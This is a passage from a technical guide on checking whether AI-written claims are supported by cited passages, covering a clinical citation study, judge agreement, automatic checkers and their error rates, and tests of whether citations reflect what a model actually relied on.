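The claim is "The filter removes 95% of lead from household water". The passage is "In bench tests at pH 7, the filter removed up to 95% of dissolved lead."

| Part of the claim | What the passage establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes lead | It removed dissolved lead in bench tests | Supported |
| It removes 95% of the lead | The highest result was 95%, for dissolved lead only | Overstated |
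| It does so in household water | Nothing about household water | No evidence |

The verdict is "partially supported" because the claim has three faults. It omits "up to", which makes it too strong by presenting a maximum as a normal result. It omits "dissolved", which widens its scope to include lead carried in water as particles. It also adds the detail "household water", which replaces the test conditions with others that the passage doesn't mention.

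The judge in the clinical study recorded only one fault per claim. It would have labelled this one "widened scope", because its instructions ranked scope above strength, and strength above added details. One label is enough for counting errors, but a user who wants to correct the claim needs to know about all three faults.

The passage fully supports this version: "In bench tests on water at pH 7, the filter removed as much as 95% of the dissolved lead." This is much weaker than the original claim. One test could have reached 95% while the others stayed well below it, so a buyer would still need the full table of results.

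The system should offer the new wording as a suggestion and keep the verdict on the original claim visible. If it silently replaced the claim and then reported "fully supported", the user might think the verdict applied to what they had written.

Suppose the search also finds the table showing that the filter removes only 70% of lead after 600 litres of use. The original claim sets no limit on use, so the verdict changes to "contradicted". The suggested wording is still accurate because it gives only a maximum, but it would mislead without the lower figure. It should add "and 70% of the lead after 600 litres", with its own evidence link.

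### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues' September 2026 study measures how often models attach enough evidence to what they write. It uses three American Heart Association guidelines, on cardiovascular disease prevention, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections, three for each: a request for a fact, a case about one patient, and a question about how to discuss the subject with a patient.

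All fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question, so differences in search could not affect the comparison. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim. The answers then went through a series of tests:

1. Software divided each answer into sentences, and a language model kept those that made a checkable clinical claim.
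2. Software looked for a citation attached to each claim. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. A verbatim check removed quotations that did not appear in the cited section.
4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the question, the claim and the remaining quotations, and chose one of the four verdicts. It did this three times, and the majority decided.
5. If a claim was only partially supported because of an added detail, the same model searched all the sections that the answering model had received for text to support the whole claim. Software then confirmed that this text was verbatim.

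The table shows the results for eight of the models, as percentages of all their claims.

| Model | Claims | With a genuine quotation | Fully supported by quotations | Fully supported after the extra search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 535 | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
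| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had at least one genuine quotation. The quotations fully supported 244 claims (37.1% of the 658), partially supported 399, did not support two, and contradicted none. In 345 of the 399 partially supported claims, the only fault was an added detail, and the extra search found adequate text for 316 of these. Adding those 316 to the 244 gives 560 claims, or 85.1% of the 658.

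Of the remaining 98 claims, 13 had no genuine quotation, 2 had quotations that didn't support them at all, and 54 overstated the strength, scope or cause. The search found no adequate text for the other 29.

GPT-5.4 reached 75.6% before the extra search, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5, but the gap fell to less than eight points afterwards. Both models usually had evidence for what they wrote, but GPT-5.4 was much better at attaching it to its claims. Whenever the verdict is "partially supported", a developer can run a second search for the missing part and then judge all the passages together.

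A detail missing from a quotation may be in the next sentence of the guideline, so the results do not show that 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims were false.

The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because the model that searched for more text also decided whether that text was sufficient, and nobody compared its decisions with human ones. A second search will probably also help less with users' claims. The models in the study wrote their claims from the guidelines, whereas a user's claim may come from an advertisement and have no support in the uploaded files.

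### Effects of the judge, claim length and prompt

To validate the judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of a claim and its quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had called 30 of these fully supported, 30 partially supported, and 10 not supported or contradicted. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.853 with each other, and of 0.858 and 0.810 with the judge. In other words, the judge agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

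Whenever an annotator disagreed with the judge, the annotator gave the claim more credit. Both annotators accepted all 30 "fully supported" verdicts, but one upgraded four of the 30 "partially supported" verdicts to full support and the other upgraded five. If the same proportions held for Claude Opus 5's 399 partial verdicts, its rate of full support would rise from 37.1% to between 45% and 47%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests the judge was somewhat strict.

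The share of claims judged fully supported varied with the judge, but it was about twice as high for GPT-5.4 as for Claude Opus 5 under all three judges. Among claims with a genuine quotation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's fully supported. GPT-5 mini gave almost the same figures, 38.9% and 76.3%, while Grok 4.3 was stricter, at 29.6% and 64.1%.

The 37.1% figure also comes from the lowest of three runs. Claude Opus 5 reached 43.4% and 43.2% in the other two, and averaged 41.2% across all three. GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4%.

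Longer claims need more evidence, and both models had less success with them. These are the shares of claims with a genuine quotation that were fully supported:

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25–34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

More than half of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, its overall success rate would have been 44.5% instead of 37.8%. Length therefore accounts for about 7 of the 39 percentage points between them, and most of the difference comes from how well the models chose their quotations.

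The original prompt's request for "a SHORT verbatim passage" may have encouraged incomplete evidence. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with one instruction changed, asking for a passage that supported every point in the claim. Claude Opus 5's rate rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%, about 13 and 10 points above their averages over three runs. Across all the models, the quotations became 27% longer.

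The stricter instruction is worth using with a capable model because it requires little beyond some extra reading. With GPT-4.1 mini, a weak model, it lowered the share of claims with genuine quotations from 36.3% to 21.1% and the share with full support from 13.2% to 8.3%. Even with the stricter instruction, almost half of Claude Opus 5's claims lacked full support, so the instruction can't replace checking each part of a claim.

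### When models cite too few documents

The clinical study relied on a language model to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Buchmann and Gurevych avoided this by using questions for which they already knew the answer and the necessary documents. Each of 18 models received about 20 documents per question, most of them irrelevant. For correct answers only, the researchers measured what share of the necessary documents the model had cited. They limited the number of citations that counted, so a model could not score well by citing everything.

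| Model | One document needed | Chain of two to four facts | Two linked facts or a time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.6% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 74.2% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 14.1% | 8.6% |

All but the smallest models could reliably cite a single document. When several documents were needed, every model left some out, and the models tended to give too few citations overall. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so newer models may well do better, but all five model families had this weakness.

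A necessary document may not contain the answer. For example, the document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital never mentions the date of the coup. Buchmann and Gurevych call this an implicit relation, which is a particular problem for software that finds evidence by matching words, such as BM25. When they searched with the question and the correct answer, BM25 found 98.5% of the necessary documents if the answer appeared in the text, but only 68.3% on questions with a yes-or-no answer.

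Buchmann and Gurevych combined the citations that a model wrote with search results and the model's attention values, which are internal numbers that control how much each part of the input influences the next word. This gave a relative improvement of at least 5% on average over the model's own citations. Developers can normally get attention values only from models they run themselves, but anyone can add the search.

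When a claim depends on a chain of facts, the system should request evidence for each one. In the example of model A2, it needs one passage that gives the lead result and another that identifies A2 as the household filter. A single request for "the source" is likely to return only the passage with the number.

### Statements that are not in the document

A model sometimes adds a statement that the file does not contain, so no search can find evidence for it. The AI company Vectara measures how often this happens when models summarise a document. Its current leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara instructs each model to use only the information in the article and not to infer anything. Vectara's own detection model gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

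At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with 3.3% of its summaries flagged. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Models added more unsupported content when the articles were long or complex, so technical manuals and long contracts are probably riskier than short letters. These results are a year old and are of little use for choosing a model now.

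The leaderboard counts a ten-sentence summary the same way whether one sentence is unsupported or all ten are. If every summary had ten statements and errors occurred independently, Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% would mean that about 1.5% of its statements were unsupported. In the clinical study, 347 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, or 53%, contained a detail missing from their quotations. The models and documents were different, but most of the gap probably arises because the leaderboard's judges checked against a whole article, while the clinical study's judges checked against a short quotation. The missing details were usually somewhere in the text that the model had read, which fits this explanation.

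The rates also depend on Vectara's detector, which can make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper with co-authors from the company, examines the challenges of using the detector. The paper also reports that models given a source still frequently contradict it or add unsupported information.

To save money, some systems summarise long files and check claims against the summaries. If a summary contains a sentence with no basis in the file, the system can use that sentence as evidence for a claim that the file does not support. The system can use a summary to decide which pages to read, but it should base its verdict on the pages themselves.

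## Checking support with a second model or a fixed rule

A checker reassesses whether a cited passage supports the claim. It can catch a citation that overstates the passage's support before a reader sees it. But the checker also makes mistakes, and a bad citation that has passed a check looks more trustworthy than an unchecked one.

### Kinds of checker

The oldest automatic checkers are entailment models, such as the one ALCE uses to score citations. They are small and fast, but many accept only a short passage, and they perform poorly on claims that need a calculation.

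Newer small checkers are trained specifically to compare a claim with a source document. One of them, MiniCheck, was trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims and could match GPT-4 at this task in 2024. In 2026, several companies released decision models, which choose an answer from a fixed list and assign it a probability without writing text.

A general language model can do the same job if the prompt defines the verdicts. This is the most flexible option because the model can return any of the four verdicts, use headings and definitions as context, and identify the part of the claim that lacks evidence.

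A panel puts the same claim to several models and combines their answers. A judge model may favour responses from its own model family, as OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes. The *FACTS grounding paper* describes a benchmark that uses a panel to reduce this bias.

Fixed rules can check numbers, names and identifiers without a model. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes four such rules for explanations of credit-card recommendations. The cited evidence must exist, every name must be on an approved list, every number must match one in the source data, and the evidence must be the right type for the claim. For example, a claim comparing two cards must cite a comparison. The rules check a typical explanation in about nine microseconds and always give the same result for the same input.

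Fixed rules can still reject supported claims and accept unsupported ones. The number rule rejected 2400.0 because the source had 2400.00. The rules also check only the names and numbers that the writing model lists, so they passed a claim with an unsupported phrase that the model had left off its list. A rule for uploaded files should extract the numbers from the claim itself and convert them to a common form before comparing them with those in the source.

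| Checker | What it compares | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | The claim and a short passage | Calculations and facts spread over several passages |
| Small trained checker | The claim and a longer text | One wrong detail in an otherwise accurate claim |
| General language model | The claim, the passage and any context in the prompt | Errors it shares with the model that wrote the verdict |
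| Panel of models | The same as its members | Errors that most of its members make |
| Fixed rule | Numbers, names and identifiers | Meaning, such as "removed" and "did not remove" |

### How researchers score checkers

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets in which expert annotators labelled whether a document supports a claim. The test set contains 29,320 claims from news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia and answers written by language models.

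Each label is only yes or no, so partially supported claims and contradicted claims both count as unsupported. A system that uses such a checker has to run it on each part of a claim to find partial support, and it needs a separate test for contradictions.

The benchmark uses balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most of the claims in some datasets are supported. In RAGTruth, the largest dataset, 15,102 of the 16,371 claims are supported, so a program that marked every claim as supported would be right 92% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. The final score is the average over the eleven datasets, so the 358 claims in WiCE, a set of Wikipedia citations, count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth.

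Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy and make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a decision model, Jev 1.13.0, with a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. (Both researchers work for the company CustomGPT.ai.) Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference too small to show which is better. But of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev wrongly accepted 46 and GPT-6 Astra wrongly accepted 28.

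Accepting a bad evidence link is usually more harmful than rejecting a good one, so the share of unsupported claims caught matters more than the average. GPT-6 Astra caught a larger share than Jev, but it cost $8.93 per thousand claims, compared with about five cents for Jev.

One compromise is to use Jev's verdict when its confidence is high and send the other claims to the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. This reduced the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims with about the same balanced accuracy. However, sending the same share of claims at random did equally well, so Jev's confidence was not a useful guide to its errors. Routing by confidence also passed 19.2% of the unsupported claims, five percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

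### The best checkers in November 2026

The best systems now average about 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for its own system and 79.45% for nimble-v4-max, which had the highest score on the public leaderboard in mid-November. The difference is too small to be meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. The top five systems on the leaderboard are within one point of each other.

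Hobbs and Hinson founded and partly own the company that sells GauntletScore, and they keep its code and prompts secret. But they stopped changing the system before running the test and released its answer to every claim, so anyone can recompute the score.

The average conceals wide differences between datasets. The last column of the table shows how many of the unsupported claims GauntletScore caught.

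| Dataset | GauntletScore | Six leading published systems | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 90.6% | 88.6–91.6% | 85.3% |
| LFQA | 89.3% | 82.7–89.2% | 88.7% |
| RAGTruth | 87.8% | 87.0–90.5% | 90.8% |
| WiCE | 81.9% | 82.7–87.1% | 92.7% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 76.5% | 63.9–67.8% | 57.9% |
| ExpertQA | 60.0% | 59.0–60.6% | 59.5% |

On ExpertQA, which contains answers to expert-written questions, every leading system scores only about ten points above guessing. A developer therefore cannot assume that a checker that averages 79.5% will do as well on contracts or laboratory reports. Even on one benchmark, the score depends on the sample and the prompt. Jev scores 78.7% on the leaderboard, more than five points higher than in Do Rosario and Atef's test.

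GauntletScore is a panel with some fixed rules. It breaks a claim into parts and asks two inexpensive decision models about each part. It also asks a general language model, unless both decision models have found the claim supported with high confidence. Evidence against the claim counts only if two of the models agree on it.

Breaking up the claim helped most with AggreFact-CNN, whose claims are news summaries of several sentences, typically with a single wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the better of its two decision models caught 21 when it judged each summary whole. In eight of the 15 summaries that only the panel judged correctly, the difference came from reading one sentence at a time. A user's compound claim has the same structure, so there is good reason to check its parts separately.

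The same strictness hurt GauntletScore on WiCE, where it passed 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for that decision model. It often rejected a supported claim because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. Over the whole test, its rule for comparing numbers caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. The benchmark has far fewer unsupported claims than supported ones, so the rule may not have lowered balanced accuracy, but failing it would be a poor reason to reject a link automatically.

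It isn't clear that the GauntletScore panel is more accurate than its strongest member, a general language model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the panel had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% and the model alone had 79.6%, a gap well within the margin of error. The model caught slightly more unsupported claims, and the panel passed slightly more supported ones.

### How many bad links get through

The share of bad links among those a checker passes depends on both the checker's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of links that were bad before checking.

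In a hypothetical example, a system produces 100 links, 20 of them unsupported, and a checker passes 89% of the supported links and catches 67% of the unsupported ones. These are roughly the rates for each of the two decision models in GauntletScore when working alone.

- Of the 80 supported links, the checker passes 71.2 and wrongly flags 8.8.
- Of the 20 unsupported links, it catches 13.4 and lets 6.6 through.

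About 78 links pass, and 6.6 of them, or 8.5%, are unsupported. About 22 are flagged, and 8.8 of those are sound.

Now suppose only five of the 100 links are unsupported. The checker passes 1.7 of them, so 1.9% of the passed links are unsupported. But it flags 10.5 supported links and only 3.4 unsupported ones, so three out of four warnings are false alarms. The table compares these results with those of a stricter checker that has GauntletScore's average rates of 82% and 77%.

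| Checker | Unsupported links in 100 | Unsupported share of passed links | Sound share of flagged links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 89%, catches 67% | 20 | 8.5% | 40% |
| Passes 89%, catches 67% | 5 | 1.9% | 76% |
| Passes 82%, catches 77% | 20 | 6.6% | 48% |
| Passes 82%, catches 77% | 5 | 1.5% | 82% |

The general formula for the third column is

unsupported share of passed links = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*u*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *u*)*p*),

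where *u* is the share of all links that are unsupported, *c* is the share of unsupported links the checker catches and *p* is the share of supported links it passes.

The base rate can be much higher than 20%. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, about 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims lacked full support from their quotations. If the first checker had the same error rates on those claims, nearly 39% of the links it passed would still lack full support. The real figure could be higher, because a quotation that covers most of a claim is harder to reject than one on a different subject.

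Because many flagged links are sound, a flag should trigger another search for evidence instead of an automatic rejection. Hobbs and Hinson also warn that false alarms teach people to ignore the checker. To find *u*, *c* and *p* for a particular product, a developer has to label a sample of its real links by hand and measure each value separately.

### Combining a strict rule with a language model

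Two checkers are more useful together if they make different mistakes. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested such a pair on research papers written by AI agents. The agents had saved their experimental results in files, so the researchers could trace each number in a paper to the experiment that produced it. The evidence was data files and logs, not PDFs, but the problem is much like finding the right cell in a long financial report.

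Annotators labelled 211 numerical claims from 18 papers and found that 53 had no proper support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as a mean, and another reported the result of a single run as an average.

Checking that a number appears somewhere in the files is almost useless against this error. Depending on the sample, that test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. The researchers therefore wrote a stricter rule:

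1. Find every value in the files that matches the claim's number after rounding.
2. Compare the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each matching value, and score how much they overlap.
3. Repeat the search with ten slightly different numbers as decoys.
4. Accept the claim only if its score reaches a minimum and beats the score of every decoy.

If *C* is the set of words around the claim's number and *E* is the set of words in the value's labels, the score is

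score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

where the bars mean the number of words in a set. The score rises when the two sets share words and falls when either contains many others. In one paper, an agent gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. The value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting with few words in common, so the rule did not accept it.

The language-model verifier was Claude Opus 5.5. It received the annotators' instructions, the text around the number and the three best matches from the files.

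| All 211 claims | Strict rule | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 49% | 95% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 7 of 53 | 19 of 53 |

The language model rarely rejected a good claim but accepted more than a third of the bad ones, all of which used real numbers from the wrong place. The rule accepted far fewer bad claims but left half of the good ones undecided. A failed match was poor evidence that a number was wrong. In papers held out for the final test, annotators found proper support for 19 of the 31 claims the rule had not accepted.

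Agreement between the rule and the language model was much stronger evidence that a claim was supported. Of the 129 claims not used to tune any method, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported. The 129 included 35 unsupported claims. The rule wrongly accepted six of these and the language model eleven, but they shared only one mistake. If their errors were independent, they would share about two. The numbers are small, but they suggest that matching labels and reading for meaning fail on different claims.

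Agreement between similar models can also help. When both of GauntletScore's decision models passed a claim with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. These 5,911 claims made up only a fifth of the test, though, and 78% of all claims in the test were supported anyway.

A system for uploaded files could therefore mark a numerical link as checked only when a rule and a model both accept it, and use the model alone to pick out promising links among the rest. The study left out whole numbers, but if its rule accepted them, it would pass the false claim about the invented annual report, that warranty returns rose to 1,910 in 2025, because the value's label, "warranty returns", overlaps well with the claim and there is no decoy value nearby. For tables, the rule should also require every year, unit and product name in the claim to match the cell's labels.

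### When the checker reads past the citation

A checker often receives more than the cited passage, because the passage may need context. This extra text can determine the verdict. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect can be strong.

In one test, an AI system makes a statement about a patient's chest X-ray and cites a passage from a medical reference site. The checker also receives the radiologist's report on that patient. The statement is acceptable only if it agrees with the report and the cited passage supports it. For example, "The heart is enlarged" may be correct for the patient even though the cited passage is about something else.

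The researchers set each checker's cut-off so that it accepted 90% of the sound examples in the main test set. They then tested the checkers on statements that agreed with the report but whose citations didn't support them. Five general language models accepted 83.0% of these statements on average, while eleven checkers trained for the task accepted 16.9%.

The training examples paired the same statement and report with a supporting passage and with an irrelevant one, and the same statement and passage with reports that agreed and disagreed. A checker had to use both the passage and the report to judge every example correctly. Training on these examples cut the acceptance rate for badly cited statements from 87.8% to 12.3% in Qwen3-8B, a small language model.

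When the passages came from articles that the trained checkers had not seen, the checkers accepted only 18% to 73% of the statements that had an agreeing report and a supporting citation, while the language models accepted 79% to 95%. A specialised checker may therefore reject good evidence because the wording is unfamiliar, which is a serious drawback for a product that accepts any document a user uploads.

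A checking model that receives the whole uploaded file may approve a link to page 12 because page 30 proves the claim. The simplest precaution is to make two separate calls. The first gives the model only the claim, the cited passage, and the headings, notes and definitions that the link will show to the reader. The second gives it the rest of the file and asks it to look for contradictions.

Developers can test a checker for this fault by replacing the cited passage with another one from the same file. If the verdict stays at "fully supported", the checker is probably basing it on something other than the cited passage. Passing this test isn't enough. In the X-ray study, a simple word-matching program passed the usual tests of removing or replacing the citation, even though it never received the patient's report. Developers should also keep the passage and change one fact in the claim, such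 as the year or the dose, to see whether the verdict changes.

### Unstable verdicts and shared errors

A language model may give a different verdict when it judges again whether the same passage supports a claim. Cochran reran GPT-5.4 with the same prompt on claims and passages it had already scored. The verdict changed for 24 of 241 claims (10%) in one group and 19 of 132 (14%) in another. The overall share of supported claims moved by less than four percentage points, so a developer who tracked only that share would miss most of the changes, though a user who checked the same claim twice might notice one.

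Running the checker three times and taking the majority verdict, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this problem. If each run had an independent 10% chance of differing from the checker's usual verdict, the majority would differ from it about 3% of the time. Verdicts on borderline links change more often than those on clear ones, so the software should also store the individual votes and treat a split as a sign of doubt.

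Repeating a check cannot correct an error that occurs every time. In Cochran's first analysis, a program cut each cited passage to its first 1,500 characters before the scorer received it, though many passages were about 2,500 characters long. The scorer found that 18.9% of one system's cited claims had full support. A second run on the shortened passages gave a similar figure, 22.7%, which could easily have been mistaken for confirmation. Comparing the verdicts with human ones exposed the fault. With the full passages, the figure was 53.8%. Software should save the exact text that the checker received, so that someone can tell whether the checker judged badly or was missing text.

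The writing model and the checker can also make the same error. If OCR has turned 420 into 426, both will read 426. If both learned the usual dose of a drug in training, both may assume it when the passage leaves it out. Checking with a different model helps only with the second problem, and only if the two models have learned different things. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which a different model found errors that a reviewer using the same model missed, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence.

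Changing the checker can also change how strict the check is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges of research integrity on 30 papers by AI agents. Each model's verdicts on individual criteria matched across repeated runs at least 93% of the time, but the two models' verdicts matched only 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed six. The two also ran in different software, so the choice of model may not explain the whole gap. When a product switches to a new checker, its share of "fully supported" links may rise even though the links are no better. Its developers should run both checkers on a fixed sample before switching.

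### Tables and images

Most evidence about checkers comes from tests on running text. LLM-AggreFact supplies text documents, and the checkers in the X-ray study read the radiologist's report, not the X-ray. Good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a checker can read a chart or a complicated table.

Cochran gives an example of a scorer misjudging a claim based on a table. An answer gave a hazard ratio, a measure of relative risk, of 1.38. The scorer called this contradicted because the cited table contained 1.37. The table had both values, one for a broad definition of serious heart problems and one for a narrower one, and the answer had reported both correctly. A rule that searched only for the number would have passed the claim, but it would also have passed an answer that swapped the two definitions.

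For tables, the checker should be given the labelled values that the software stored when it read the file, and the table's title, units and notes. It should also be given neighbouring rows or columns with similar labels, because it cannot detect a mix-up between two definitions if it is given only one.

If the evidence is a chart or photograph, a text-only checker compares the claim with a description produced by earlier software, so it will miss errors in that description. A vision-language model can process the image itself, but including the claim in the prompt suggests the answer. To avoid this, the software can ask the model for the relevant value before giving it the claim, then use a fixed rule to compare that value with the one in the claim. For a bar chart with no printed values, the rule has to allow for a margin of error, and a person should check any claim that falls inside that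 margin.

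## Telling whether the verdict rests on the cited passage

A checker can establish that a passage supports a claim, but not that the model used the passage to reach its verdict. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany could call that claim "fully supported" and cite an uploaded travel guide without having used it. The verdict and citation would look the same if the model had taken the fact from the guide.

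Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on what the model wrote. Reliance is that causal effect, and it can occur without support, as when a model gives a wrong verdict because it misread a passage.

Wallat and colleagues describe citations added after the verdict as unfaithful by design, because the search for them ignores what produced the verdict. A model that cites passages while writing its verdict can rely on them, but it may not.

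### When reliance matters

Someone who needs a source for a sentence in a brochure only needs a passage that supports it, so a citation added afterwards is good enough if it passes the checks for location and support.

Whether the model relied on the cited passage matters when someone wants to know why it gave its verdict. If an insurer uses a model to check statements against a medical file and a claimant disputes the result, a reviewer will start with the cited passage. If the model relied on a different page, the reviewer may correct the cited passage and still get the same wrong verdict.

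Reliance also matters when the file may change. If the laboratory corrects the figure in its water filter report from 95% to 59%, a model that relies on the report should change its verdict, but a model that learned the 95% figure from old advertisements might not. Developers who haven't tested reliance should therefore label their product's links "supporting passages" rather than reasons for the verdict.

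### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations follow wording instead of content. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The version they tested was compressed to run on one graphics card. They gave it real users' questions and five Wikipedia passages to use in its answers.

1. The model wrote an answer with citations. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it attached its citations to the words "Carl Weathers".
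2. The researchers added the cited words to another passage. In this example, they put "Carl Weathers" at the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They asked the question again and recorded whether the model now cited the altered passage for the same words. In the Nixon example, it did.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Cases in which the same words reappeared | Altered passage cited |
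|---|---|---|
| Passage from an unrelated question | 936 | 12% |
| Relevant passage the answer had not cited | 476 | 57% |
| Passage cited for a different statement | 525 | 55% |

The 57% is a share of these altered cases, so it doesn't mean that the model fails to rely on the cited passage in 57% of its ordinary citations. It also leaves out 226 cases in which the original words did not reappear. Including them would lower the figure to 39%.

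In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. When they planted four words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the model moved its citation to that passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set that used web text. In one case, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

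The citation format probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement and could add another, while Qwen2.5-7B had to give exactly one citation per sentence.

The control also showed that counting citations anywhere in an answer can overstate the effect of planted words. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because the test had selected passages that were already cited. Counting only citations for the right sentence gave 11% to 20%.

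Models that answer more accurately may not cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None showed a detectable improvement in faithfulness, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test could have missed changes of a few percentage points, and it supplied the passages instead of letting the agents search as they had in training.

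Planting words can show that a citation follows a superficial match, but not where the answer came from. The model may have read about the Joker in the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model might simply be following an instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The values at the position of the answer itself were not among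 the strongest influences. By amplifying the parts of the network that promoted citation, the researchers restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

This suggests that partly separate processes determine what one small model answers and whether it cites a source. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that nobody can establish faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone. That is a fair point about the model's internal process, but a user can still test whether the verdict changes with the file by changing the file and asking again.

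### Removing or altering the passage

To test one verdict, a developer can run the model again with different versions of the file:

1. Judge the claim several times with the original file, to find out how often the verdict changes by chance.
2. Remove the cited passage, from both the extracted text and the page image, and judge the claim again.
3. Restore it and remove an unrelated passage of similar length. This shows how much any removal disturbs the verdict.
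4. Restore everything and change the fact in the cited passage, for example from 95% to 59%.
5. Judge the claim with no file at all, to find out what the model would say from training.

The results of the second and fourth steps are most informative together. Suppose the original verdict was "fully supported" and no other passage mentions the figure:

| Passage removed | Fact altered | Likely explanation |
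|---|---|---|
| Not supported | Contradicted | The verdict depended on the passage |
| Fully supported | Contradicted | The model used the passage, but its training would have led to the same verdict |
| Fully supported | Fully supported | The verdict came from training |

Removing the passage can leave the verdict unchanged but make the model much less certain of it, so measuring probability gives a more sensitive test. The developer records the probability of the original verdict with the passage and without it. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, the developer can run each version twenty times and count the verdicts.

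*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for every sentence in a long text. It distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. The simplest contributive method removes one sentence at a time and reruns the model, so a text of 98 sentences needs 98 extra runs.

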